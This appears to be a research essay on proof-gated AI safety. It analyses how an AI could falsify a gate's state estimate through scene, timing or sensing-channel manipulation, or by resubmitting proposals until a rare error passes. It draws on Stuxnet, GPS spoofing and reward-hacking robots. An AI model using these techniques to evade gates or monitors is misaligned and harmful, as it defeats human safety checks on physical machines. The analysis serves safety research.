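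Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that a system should infer initial conditions from observations and allow conservatively for uncertainty, whether or not its probabilities are known. Dickson complained that such a large problem received only a footnote and no solution. That is a little unfair, since the footnote does propose allowing for uncertainty, the same solution that Ammann later defended at length. Both versions have the same weakness, which is that the observations may come from a scene the AI has arranged.

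Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, they reason, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. Applied to sensors, the argument would be that an AI can reliably spoof a sensor only if it can predict the sensor's errors, so designers could in principle predict them too.

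This is true, but the designers have a much larger task. The AI needs only one method that works. If it knows that dim light adds 0.6 m to the reading, it can crash the cart. The designers need to know, before the AI starts work, the largest error that any arrangement of the room could cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to the argument from manipulation when they criticise safety testing. They point out that a test result is informative only if the conditions in use resemble those in the test, and that powerful AI will itself create new conditions. In their example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles becomes less informative if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. They add that a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave differently.

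The paper uses these points to argue for proofs over tests. But a sensor's error bound usually comes from tests too, and a proof that uses the bound can be no more reliable than those tests. So the defenders' case against testing already contains most of the argument from manipulation, although they don't apply it to the sensors their proofs rely on.

### A model of the adversary

Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, that security requires a model of the adversary. If the adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers provided, proofs about software are enough. Defending against physical attacks requires a model of the physical device and a proof of security against a whole class of adversaries, which he says goes beyond today's common practice. Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro had already proposed such a project in *Provably Safe AI* (2024).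 It aims to show, in some domain, that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state.

This reply comes closest to meeting the argument, because a model of the adversary limits premise 3. For the cart, the model might assume the AI can set the lamps to any brightness and drive anywhere in the room, but can't touch the sensor or move other objects. Designers could then look for the largest error the AI could cause in these ways and set the margin to cover it.

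Writing such a model is hard, however. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, who has experience with provable security in cryptography, pointed out that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler concepts. The cart's adversary is also harder to model because it manipulates light in a room, whereas a cryptographic adversary mostly manipulates numbers, which a proof can describe exactly.

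Omohundro also corrected a misunderstanding about DNA. Under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board, for example, would approve a list of safe sequences, and the gate would check each request against it. The machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe for humans. This changes the sensing problem, because the gate can compare two strings of letters without observing anything outside the computer, whereas the cart, though simple to model, has to observe a room. DNA synthesis is one of the hardest cases for Dickson, but it may be one of the easier ones to protect from manipulation, provided that the machine makes the sequence it was told to make.

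None of these critics describes an AI that causes the measurement error itself. Omohundro came closer in an online discussion of the essay he wrote with Goldhaber. He distinguished uncertain quantities that an adversary cannot affect, for which ordinary probability is enough, from quantities that only appear random and that an adversary can influence. For instance, engineers have models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who interferes with the manufacture of the beams can make those models wrong. This is premise 3 applied to steel instead of sensors. Omohundro concluded that formal models must also cover the weak points in their own assumptions, though a critic might instead see a reason to distrust the models.

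A reader of Dickson's essay who favours proof-carrying code raised a similar problem in software. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet through a series of ordinary requests, one would have to account for every flaw in every system the program might reach. Dimming a lamp is also an ordinary request, but it exploits a flaw in the sensor. In the same discussion, Omohundro explained that he aims to make the infrastructure itself provably secure against AI attacks. For the cart, that would mean fitting a distance sensor that works equally well in the dark, which is the best solution wherever such a sensor exists.

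One objection on Ammann's list does involve a deceptive AI, which hides dangerous effects inside solutions that pass verification. She replies that the gate could also demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit of information per task. This rule would probably have saved the cart, because there are ways to cross a room without dimming the lamps, and the AI could not have proved that its plan was the only correct one. But the AI could still choose when to answer, and most useful tasks have more than one solution. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet the condition, and Ammann's post gives no estimate.

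### Guarantees and monitors

Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the world model and switches to a more cautious mode when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he strongly favours monitoring, but that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need it. He also ridiculed the claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative, and called the whole programme vaporware. Another commenter thought this unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had appeared less than a year earlier.

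His remark about monitoring is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design. Engineers who prove that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes still have reason to weigh the lorries. The gate's theorem also holds only under a condition, and the monitor detects when that condition fails. A monitor would be pointless only if the guarantee were unconditional. Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's statements can be read as promising such a guarantee, such as their claim that a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, but Ammann says explicitly that her approach does not promise 100% safety.

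The exchange leaves out a more serious difficulty, which is that a monitor also depends on sensor readings, so an AI that can manipulate the gate's readings may be able to manipulate the monitor's too.

### A bet about a lock

In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that one of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, would fail. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, not that they would.

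Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three consistent copies of it. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and they can study the design in advance. He wins if anyone succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If the outcome is unclear, or nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity. The first deadline is less than four weeks away, and it appears that nobody has announced a lock that meets the terms.

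Although nobody in the discussion mentioned sensors, the bet is a good test of the argument from manipulation. A common type of lock contains a row of pins, and the right key lifts each pin to the right height. In effect, the lock measures the key and opens if the measurements are correct. Someone who picks the lock produces the correct measurements without the key. A proof that the lock can't be picked would have to cover every tool that could reach the pins, so it would need the kind of adversary model that Omohundro describes.

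The participants soon ran into this problem. One asked whether a custom-built device that worked in a surprising way would count as picking. Another replied that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will mainly show that the project attracted too little effort. An expert picking a verified lock would be much stronger evidence for his view.

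### Criticism and practice since 2025

More recent critiques mostly concern problems other than sensing. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a mathematical limit on what any sound verification system can prove, however much computing power it has. The limit arises because some individual cases contain more information than the system can describe. A proof-gated device may therefore refuse some safe actions because they have no proof. These refusals make the device less useful but not less safe, whereas a false sensor reading can make it unsafe.

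*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on the formal verification of plans made by AI agents. Runtime monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees covered just one step or a short period. This fits Dickson's prediction that guarantees would be short-lived. Ammann had replied that short guarantees can be enough if the device can always return to safety, as the cart can. The survey also found that software translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a gate with accurate readings could still enforce the wrong rule.

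Supporters have concentrated on software. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His team was working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems. It says the method can secure many vulnerable components but cannot remove every risk.

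The largest change has been at Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In early 2024, the programme planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In November 2025, its director David Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. It had also abandoned a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose, because he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the same abilities soon.

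ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Projects from the first round, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

Ammann set out the new plan, which runs to the end of 2027, in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she describes runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence. Dickson pointed out in 2024 that it is difficult to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another one, and Ammann lists this problem as unsolved.

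ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, so it is not conceding that the sensing problem is insoluble. Power grids and other physical systems also remain among the programme's long-term goals. But the change limits what the programme's results can show about sensing. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data may enter a network. A firewall examines data already inside a computer, so even a complete success would not test whether a gate can rely on sensor data about a room.

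## Three ways to make a state estimate false: the scene, the timing and the sensing channel

When the cart's gate receives a reading of 1.6 m, it treats that number as the current distance to the nearest thing the cart could hit. This assumes that the number is what the sensor measured, that the measurement is recent, and that the sensor measured the distance to that nearest object. An AI can make the state estimate false by breaking any one of these assumptions.

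Scene manipulation changes the physical surroundings so that correct, recent readings from working sensors lead to a false estimate of the conditions that matter. Timing manipulation exploits or widens the interval between measurement and action, so that the gate treats a once-correct reading as newer than it is. Channel manipulation alters readings inside the sensor or between the sensor and the gate, so that the gate receives false values.

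All of these methods attack what Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, call state integrity, meaning that a machine's representation of the current world should match the real one. They warn that a confident but wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear certified, whereas in the cart example the certificate is genuine but the state estimate is false.

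### Three crashes from one reading

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, a low crate stands 0.8 m ahead, and the gate receives a reading of 1.6 m. The reading is above the 1.5 m threshold, so the AI can prove that the cart can stop from any distance between 1.3 m and 1.9 m. The checker accepts the proof and the cart continues. But the cart needs 1.2 m to stop, so it is already too close to the crate.

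In the scene version, the sensor sends beams at several heights and reports the shortest distance. It ignores anything within 20 cm, because that is the cart's own cargo. Earlier, the AI stacked a load on the front of the cart, which the gate allowed because the specification forbids only collisions. The load blocks the lower beams, which would have struck the crate. The upper beams pass over the load and the crate and reach the wall behind, 1.6 m away. The sensor reports the distance to the wall correctly, but the gate's resulting estimate, that the cart has 1.6 m of clear floor, is false.

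In the timing version, nothing hides the crate, and the sensor's reading of 1.6 m was correct when it was taken 0.4 s ago. But the AI filled the network that carries the readings with other traffic, so this one arrived late, and the cart has since moved 0.8 m. The proof assumes that at most 0.1 s passes between a measurement and the brakes taking hold. This gate starts counting only when a reading arrives, so it doesn't detect the delay.

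In the channel version, the AI has gained access to the sensor's software and adds 0.8 m to every measurement.

A tenth of a second later, the cart is 0.6 m from the crate, but the gate receives a reading of 1.4 m, whichever method the AI used. The gate refuses permission and the cart brakes, but it needs 1.0 m to stop and hits the crate at about 1.3 m/s. Because the gate receives the same numbers in all three cases, no rule based only on those numbers could distinguish them. Each case needs a different repair. A sensor mounted below the load would detect the crate, a time stamp added at the moment of measurement would expose the delay, and keeping the AI out of the sensor's software would prevent it from adding a false amount to the reading.

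The earlier case of the dimmed lamps is also scene manipulation, but it is a less clear example because the calculated distance was wrong too. The sensor responded to dim light as it was built to. The error came from converting that response into a distance as if the room were bright.

*Policy Library CBF* (2026) presents a method for keeping robots clear of obstacles. It explicitly assumes that the sensing works and leaves certifying the perception software to others.

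### A hand in front of a camera

The best-known example of scene manipulation by a machine comes from a 2017 experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing down a goal for them. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robots learned to behave in ways the program rated highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

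The video was accurate, but a flat image shows depth poorly, so the people watching mistakenly thought a grasp had happened. Nobody had planned the trick. It arose because training favoured whatever people approved of, and this movement looked right to them. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

A related problem has since appeared on a physical robot. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Its score came from Robometer, an AI model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction. Over five training runs in simulation, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead based the score on the simulator's record of the drawers,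 success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues then tested the trained programs on a real arm. Before the additional training, the arm failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. That rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The images were accurate throughout, but Robometer counted progress on the wrong drawer as progress on the task. To fix this, they redrew the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and scored those instead. The wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was then 10.8%.

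These experiments show that a machine can come to exploit false inferences from accurate images without anyone intending it, but not that it can defeat a gate. A person in one case and a fallible AI model in the other judged whether a task had succeeded, not whether a proposed action was safe. A gate that only compares a distance with a threshold makes a much simpler inference, so it can go wrong in fewer ways.

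### Approvals that go out of date

Programmers call the timing problem "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the classic version. A program checks that the file with a certain name is safe to open, then uses the name to open the file. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name refer to a different file. The check was correct, but the program opens a file it never checked. Operating systems reduce the danger by holding on to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use in one step that nothing can interrupt.

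Neither remedy is easy to apply in a room. The cart can't freeze its surroundings while the gate examines a proof, and its brakes take time to respond. AI agents that use a browser have a similar problem, because a page can change while the agent is deciding where to click. On the home page of *Forbes*, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot an agent was about to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten such agents and found the weakness widespread. Their remedy is to check the page again just before acting, which shortens the gap between observation and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but doesn't close it.

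An out-of-date check contributed to a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, which was accidental and involved no attacker. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of a program were updating the internet addresses through which customers reach a database service. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first copy, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the affected region. The effects on customers lasted more than 14 hours.

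Delays can also invalidate safety approvals when there is no attacker. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) simulated five computer systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a network of wireless sensors and a service that distributes jobs among servers. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable when checked were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later. The study excluded attackers, so these figures reflect only ordinary change.

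They also propose a way to estimate how long an approval will last. If a quantity can change by at most b per step and is m away from its limit, it will stay within the limit for at least m/b steps. On the cart, a reading of 1.6 m could be 0.3 m too high, and braking takes 1.0 m, which leaves 0.3 m to spare. At 2 m/s, the cart covers that distance in 0.15 s, but the reading in the timing crash was 0.4 s old.

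This calculation is sound only if b is a true maximum. Shraga and colleagues had no such maximum for their systems, so they used an average of recent changes. That cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, but they acknowledge that a sudden change can outpace the estimate. An AI that controlled the quantity could exploit this by keeping it steady until the gate had granted a long approval, then changing it abruptly. The cart is easier to protect because its top speed gives a true maximum, at least when the obstacle is stationary.

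The point from which an approval's age is measured also matters. Shraga and colleagues measure it from the original observation, which the gate in the timing crash failed to do. *LACART* (2026), a study of collision avoidance for robots, found that position estimates were 62.44 milliseconds old on average, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 6.24 cm. A proof needs a worst-case limit, and the paper cautions that this average is not one. Scanning also takes time, so *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) requires each of a robot's actions to last more than twice as long as the interval between scans.

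A deadline solves much of the timing problem. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a robot keeps moving while a language model works out what to do next. If no new plan has passed its check by a set time, the robot's own clock triggers the brakes, so safety doesn't depend on how quickly the model responds. If the cart's gate also triggered the brakes at a deadline, counted from the moment of measurement, the AI could no longer cause a crash by delaying the readings. It would have to falsify the time stamps, which would be channel manipulation.

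A deadline doesn't cover every case, because the AI may also be able to change the surroundings after a recent reading, for example by sending a second cart to push the crate closer. The designers then need a limit on how fast anything in the room can move. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which applied the concept of time of check to time of use to AI agents, counts changes made by an adversary or by any outside process. In that paper the delay harms the agent, whereas with proof-gated action the AI may benefit from it.

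### Replayed readings and a yacht off course

The most famous case of channel manipulation is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges often failed, so a protection system isolated the broken ones and released excess gas pressure. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to operators and automatic alarms while it closed valves and let the pressure rise.

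During the Stuxnet attack, the plant's legitimate control program kept running on false inputs, like a gate whose checker works perfectly but receives false readings. Stuxnet also cut that program off from the valves and operated them itself. In the cart example, this would mean both feeding the gate false readings and bypassing it. An AI that relied on false readings alone would leave the gate in control, and the gate would open in response to those readings.

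Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges in a later and simpler attack, which suspended the control program while it ran. Any monitoring software that read the speeds from the controller's memory would have found the values from before the attack, because nothing was updating them. Many accounts say that Stuxnet replayed readings during the speed changes, but Langner calls this a misconception.

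Both attacks show that channel and timing manipulation can overlap. The pressures Stuxnet replayed had been genuine when it recorded them, so their date was false, but the attackers falsified it by substituting data inside the controller. A gate that verified the source of each reading but not its time would accept a replay.

A cleaner example of a false reading is a June 2013 trial on a yacht about 30 miles off the Italian coast. Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin were on board by invitation. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), two students used a briefcase-sized transmitter on the upper deck to send faint imitations of GPS signals toward the ship's antennas. They gradually increased the strength until the false signals overpowered the real ones, and no alarm sounded.

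The team then made the navigation system report that the yacht had drifted slightly off course. The crew corrected for this reported drift, which turned the yacht away from its intended route. After several such corrections, it was on a parallel track hundreds of metres away. Humphreys said that everyone could feel the ship turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line."

The GPS trial manipulated the sensing channel, even though the researchers never touched the receiver. A receiver calculates its position from messages that satellites send for that purpose, so the satellites are part of the measuring system, and the team forged their messages. With other sensors, the distinction between manipulating the scene and manipulating the sensing channel is less clear. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Feng, Zhang and colleagues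 (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure.

The attack on Natanz and the yacht trial are good evidence that a correctly functioning system will act on false readings. Because people planned both, they provide little evidence about whether an AI would try to produce such readings.

### Looking away, seeking weak spots and blocking the view by accident

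An AI can sometimes mislead a gate by leaving part of the scene unobserved. Suppose the AI controls where the cart's sensor points and never points it at the crate. If the gate treats unobserved space as empty, it draws a false conclusion from correct readings, as in scene manipulation. If it keeps using an old reading of that space, the problem is timing. If it treats unobserved space as occupied, the cart stops and the AI gains nothing.

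*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a mathematical model of a similar situation, in which an AI learns from rewards but its own actions determine whether it can observe them. In one example, the AI is penalized while monitoring is on and can press a button to switch it off. When monitoring is off, the AI receives a symbol meaning "unobservable" instead of a numerical reward. A gate needs a similar symbol so that it never treats a missing observation as evidence that nothing is there.

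Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an AI assistant that can influence what a person observes. They define an action as interfering with observation if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information. Turning the cart's sensor away from the crate would qualify if pointing it at the crate would have made no other difference.

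They prove that even an assistant that fully shares the person's goals must sometimes interfere with what the person sees. For example, it may do better to withhold details from someone who makes more mistakes with complete information. So a blocked view alone doesn't show that the assistant has a harmful purpose, and whether real AI systems would have one is a separate question.

Emmons and colleagues also show that interference needn't produce false beliefs. A person who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for it, becoming less certain without becoming wrong. A gate could similarly use a wider error bound whenever the AI may have restricted the view. The cart's gate instead accepts each reading without widening the bound, like someone who sees 37 degrees on a thermometer and never considers how the assistant might have influenced it.

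An AI can also make a state estimate false without changing its surroundings, by going where the sensors work badly. For example, a glass door might stand across an aisle, and the sensor's beam might pass straight through it. When the cart is 0.8 m from the door, the sensor correctly measures 1.6 m to a shelf on the other side. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that what a robot observes depends on its position, because its sensors have a limited range and field of view and objects can block them. An AI that is allowed to drive can therefore partly choose what sensor data the gate receives.

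This case is closest to scene manipulation, because a correct reading leads to a false conclusion, though the AI has moved only the cart. It could also arise from training without anyone planning it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' behaviour, says that one statistical failure detector works for a robot whose control program stays fixed, but becomes less reliable if the program is trained against the detector.

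Ordinary work can also block a sensor by accident. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) mentions that when a robot reaches for an object, its arm may hide the object from the camera. Similarly, the AI may have stacked the load on the cart only because its task was to deliver it. One possible test for manipulation is whether the AI would have placed the load differently if the gate's sensor could have detected the crate anyway. If not, the blocked view was a side effect. The gate's readings can't show which it was, and the crash is the same in either case.

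### What each method requires

| Method | What the AI must be able to do | What limits the error | Main example and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Arrange objects, or choose a position, through permitted actions | The physical surroundings and the sensor's view of them | Simulated robot hand: the result of training |
| Timing | Delay readings, or change the surroundings after a check | The length of the delay and the speed of whatever moves | AWS outage: an accident |
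| Channel | Alter data in the sensor or its connections, or send the sensor forged signals | Very little, once the AI has full access | Stuxnet: human attackers; yacht: invited researchers |

Channel manipulation is the most powerful of these methods, because an AI that controls the data can report any distance. But the access is difficult to get. The first version of Stuxnet could spread only if someone installed it directly or opened an infected configuration file, and Langner infers from its precise changes to the pressure controllers that the attackers knew the plant in great detail. Designers can also deny an AI this access by keeping it away from the sensors and their connections. They would grant it by letting the AI write or maintain the software that turns raw signals into a state estimate, since that software is part of the channel.

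Timing manipulation requires less access, because the AI may only need to share a network with the sensor. However, the error it causes grows with the machine's speed. A delay of 0.4 s produces an error of 0.8 m at 2 m/s but only 0.08 m at 0.2 m/s. An AI can therefore do little with timing alone if the machine is slow and has a strict deadline.

Scene manipulation needs no access to the electronics, but it has physical limits. The load on the cart has to be tall enough to block the lower beams and short enough to leave the upper ones clear, the crate has to be low, and the wall has to be at a suitable distance behind the crate. Liu and colleagues note that the success of an attack on a robot's perception often depends on details such as viewpoint, lighting and the layout of objects. If the gate controls everything the AI can do, stacking the load and driving toward the crate must each pass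 the gate too, so the method fails when no sequence of permitted actions leads to a misleading arrangement.

These requirements affect how strongly each method supports premise 3, that the AI can influence the readings or their relation to the true state. Channel manipulation is the best-documented way to deceive real machines, but it usually depends on access that a careful designer would withhold. There is much less evidence that AI causes harm by manipulating the scene, but this method is the hardest to rule out because a machine that does useful physical work must be allowed to move itself or other things. The danger is therefore greatest for machines such as robots that rearrange cluttered warehouses.

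## Random sensor error and error selected by search

Supporters of proof-gated action can reply that a gate might be acceptable if its sensors are seldom wrong, just as people accept bridges and aircraft because they rarely fail. This reply works well for random errors, but it is much weaker when the AI's own choices determine how often errors occur.

The reply can be stated mathematically using a bound from a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues. If the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step is at most ε, the system stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the cart, each reading is a step, and the model is wrong when the sensor's error exceeds 0.3 m. If that happens with probability 0.001 per reading, the cart is safe over 100 readings with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

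### An error rate depends on the policy

The bound comes from multiplying probabilities. The cart gets through the first reading without an error with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, it gets through the second with probability at least 1 − ε, so it gets through both with probability at least (1 − ε)², and through all n with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 1 − ε bound has to hold at each reading for the AI actually in control, given everything it has done so far.

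The errors don't have to be independent. Even if they cluster, the probability of at least one error in n readings is at most nε, which is 10% here, so the cart is still safe with probability at least 90%. The weak point in this argument is the source of the value for ε.

Suppose the sensor is always wrong in dim light and never wrong otherwise, and in ordinary operation one reading in 1,000 comes from a dim part of the room. Engineers who log a million readings will find an error rate of about 0.001. That rate depends on the room and the cart's usual routes as well as the sensor. If a new AI visits the dim areas ten times as often, ε becomes 0.01 and the bound over 100 readings falls to about 37%. If the AI stays in the dim areas or switches off the lamps, ε becomes 1 and the bound falls to zero, although the sensor has not changed.

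The formula is correct in all of these cases, but it would be a mistake to measure ε under one policy and apply it to another. Dalrymple and colleagues' warning about safety tests and new conditions also applies to ε, but they don't explain how to obtain ε given this problem.

### A thousand attempts

An AI can also benefit from errors it can't cause. Suppose a gate wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and an AI submits 1,000 unsafe proposals whose chances of passing are independent. The gate refuses them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. At ten proposals a second, the AI would submit all 1,000 in less than two minutes. This can happen even if the AI intends no harm and doesn't know that the sensor makes mistakes, because it may simply revise its plan after each refusal and try again.

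This is the same calculation as the bound, which guarantees only 37% for n = 1,000. So the bound covers an AI that keeps trying, as long as n includes every proposal. An engineer who counted 100 completed actions but not 900 refusals would report 90%.

Repeated attempts matter less if they share an error. A sensor that correctly measures the distance to a crate will probably do so again a moment later from the same place, so 1,000 attempts there may be little more likely to produce an error than one. Designers can also limit the number of proposals.

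In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this kind of selection in AI systems that write programs. A system can keep writing programs until one passes the tests, but a faulty program may pass if the tests are incomplete. The researchers checked the programs that passed against a larger set of hidden tests and found that weaker models had produced more of these false successes. Extra attempts cannot reduce a model's rate of false successes. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where correct programs are rare and faulty ones that pass by luck are relatively likely.

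The same applies to a gate. Suppose it passes every safe proposal and one in 1,000 unsafe proposals. If half of the AI's proposals are safe, only about one in 1,000 accepted actions is unsafe. If only one proposal in 1,000 is safe, about half of the accepted actions are unsafe, even though the gate's error rates are the same.

Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as verifiers that never pass a wrong answer. That is true of the checker inside a gate, but the gate as a whole is only as reliable as its sensor.

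Greater ability helps in the experiments because a better programmer usually finds a correct program first. It would have the opposite effect in an AI that was looking for an unsafe action that passes the check.

### Goodhart's law

Selection of this kind is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider a regulator who cannot observe the true goal and therefore permits every state in which some measure reaches a threshold. The cart's gate does the same with the sensor reading and a threshold of 1.5 m. They describe four ways in which the measure can stop tracking the goal:

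- **Regressional:** A reading is the true distance plus noise, so the readings that pass tend to contain noise that makes the distance look longer.
- **Extremal:** Selection leads to unusual conditions, such as a very dim room, where the normal relationship between reading and distance no longer holds.
- **Causal:** The regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, for example when the operators dim the lamps to save electricity.
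- **Adversarial:** An agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure, often by producing one of the other effects.

In one of their adversarial examples, the harm is hard to detect in advance. The regulator's measure is its goal plus an error, X, and the agent favours states in which the agent's own goal multiplied by X is large. If X averages zero, the quantity the agent favours has no correlation with the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator keeps only the states with a high measure, where X tends to be positive, and the two are correlated within that group. A log of all the cart's readings could therefore look harmless even if the readings that passed the gate served the AI's purpose.

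The damage selection can do depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a measure is more likely to harm the true goal when the gap between them has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are uncommon but not negligible. If the cart's sensor can never be wrong by more than 0.3 m, even an exhaustive search gains nothing, but if it is occasionally wrong by several metres, a search may find those occasions, and a small average error offers little protection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the goal and the gap are not independent, which better describes an AI that can influence both.

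Planners that search for actions inside a learned world model have a similar problem. According to *CriticJEPA* (2026), the search can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm whose model predicted that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. After the researchers retrained the model on the planner's failures and then retrained the planner, success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. A low average error doesn't rule out this problem, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an accurate model can still rank policies in the wrong order.

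But a more sophisticated search doesn't always exploit more errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample many plans with one that also uses the model's gradients to improve them. All of them overestimated their results by similar amounts, and the paper found no evidence that adding gradients made the overestimation worse.

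None of these planners was trying to deceive anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured the effects of optimising against an imperfect measure of quality, excludes the adversarial case because models were then too weak for such strategies. It cautions that its results may not apply to models capable of them.

### A lunar rover with an untrusted planner

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (November 2026), Huang, Wei and colleagues show how much a gate can guarantee without trusting the planner. They simulated a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the work during the mission, so nobody can verify its plans beforehand. In one task, a power unit has failed, and the only working spare parts are in units that are still switched on. Removing one permanently damages the unit's connector,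 so the rover needs permission from Earth, and a reply takes about five minutes.

The rover's software lets the planner try a reversible action on a guess, because a mistake only wastes time. It allows an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every precondition, including any permission from Earth. If a precondition is still unknown, the software takes whichever set of readings would settle it with the fewest resources. This isn't strictly proof-gated action, because the planner doesn't submit a formal proof, but a simple trusted check still controls what an untrusted AI can do with the machinery.

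Huang and colleagues prove that if every measurement is true, no irreversible action starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however inaccurate the base's inventory is. The software starts with true information and updates it only from measurements, so the information stays true, and so do the preconditions it confirms.

The theorem relies on what they call Assumption 1, whose conditions correspond closely to the three methods of manipulation:

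| Condition in Assumption 1 | Manipulation that would violate it |
|---|---|
| Actions change only what the designers have declared | Scene: a load that the AI stacks on the cart also blocks the sensor |
| Nothing changes between the equipment reading and the start of the action | Timing: the AI changes the equipment after the reading |
| Every conclusive reading is true | Channel: the AI alters the data; a misleading scene can also violate this condition |

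The theorem therefore covers any planner, but only while its actions leave these conditions intact.

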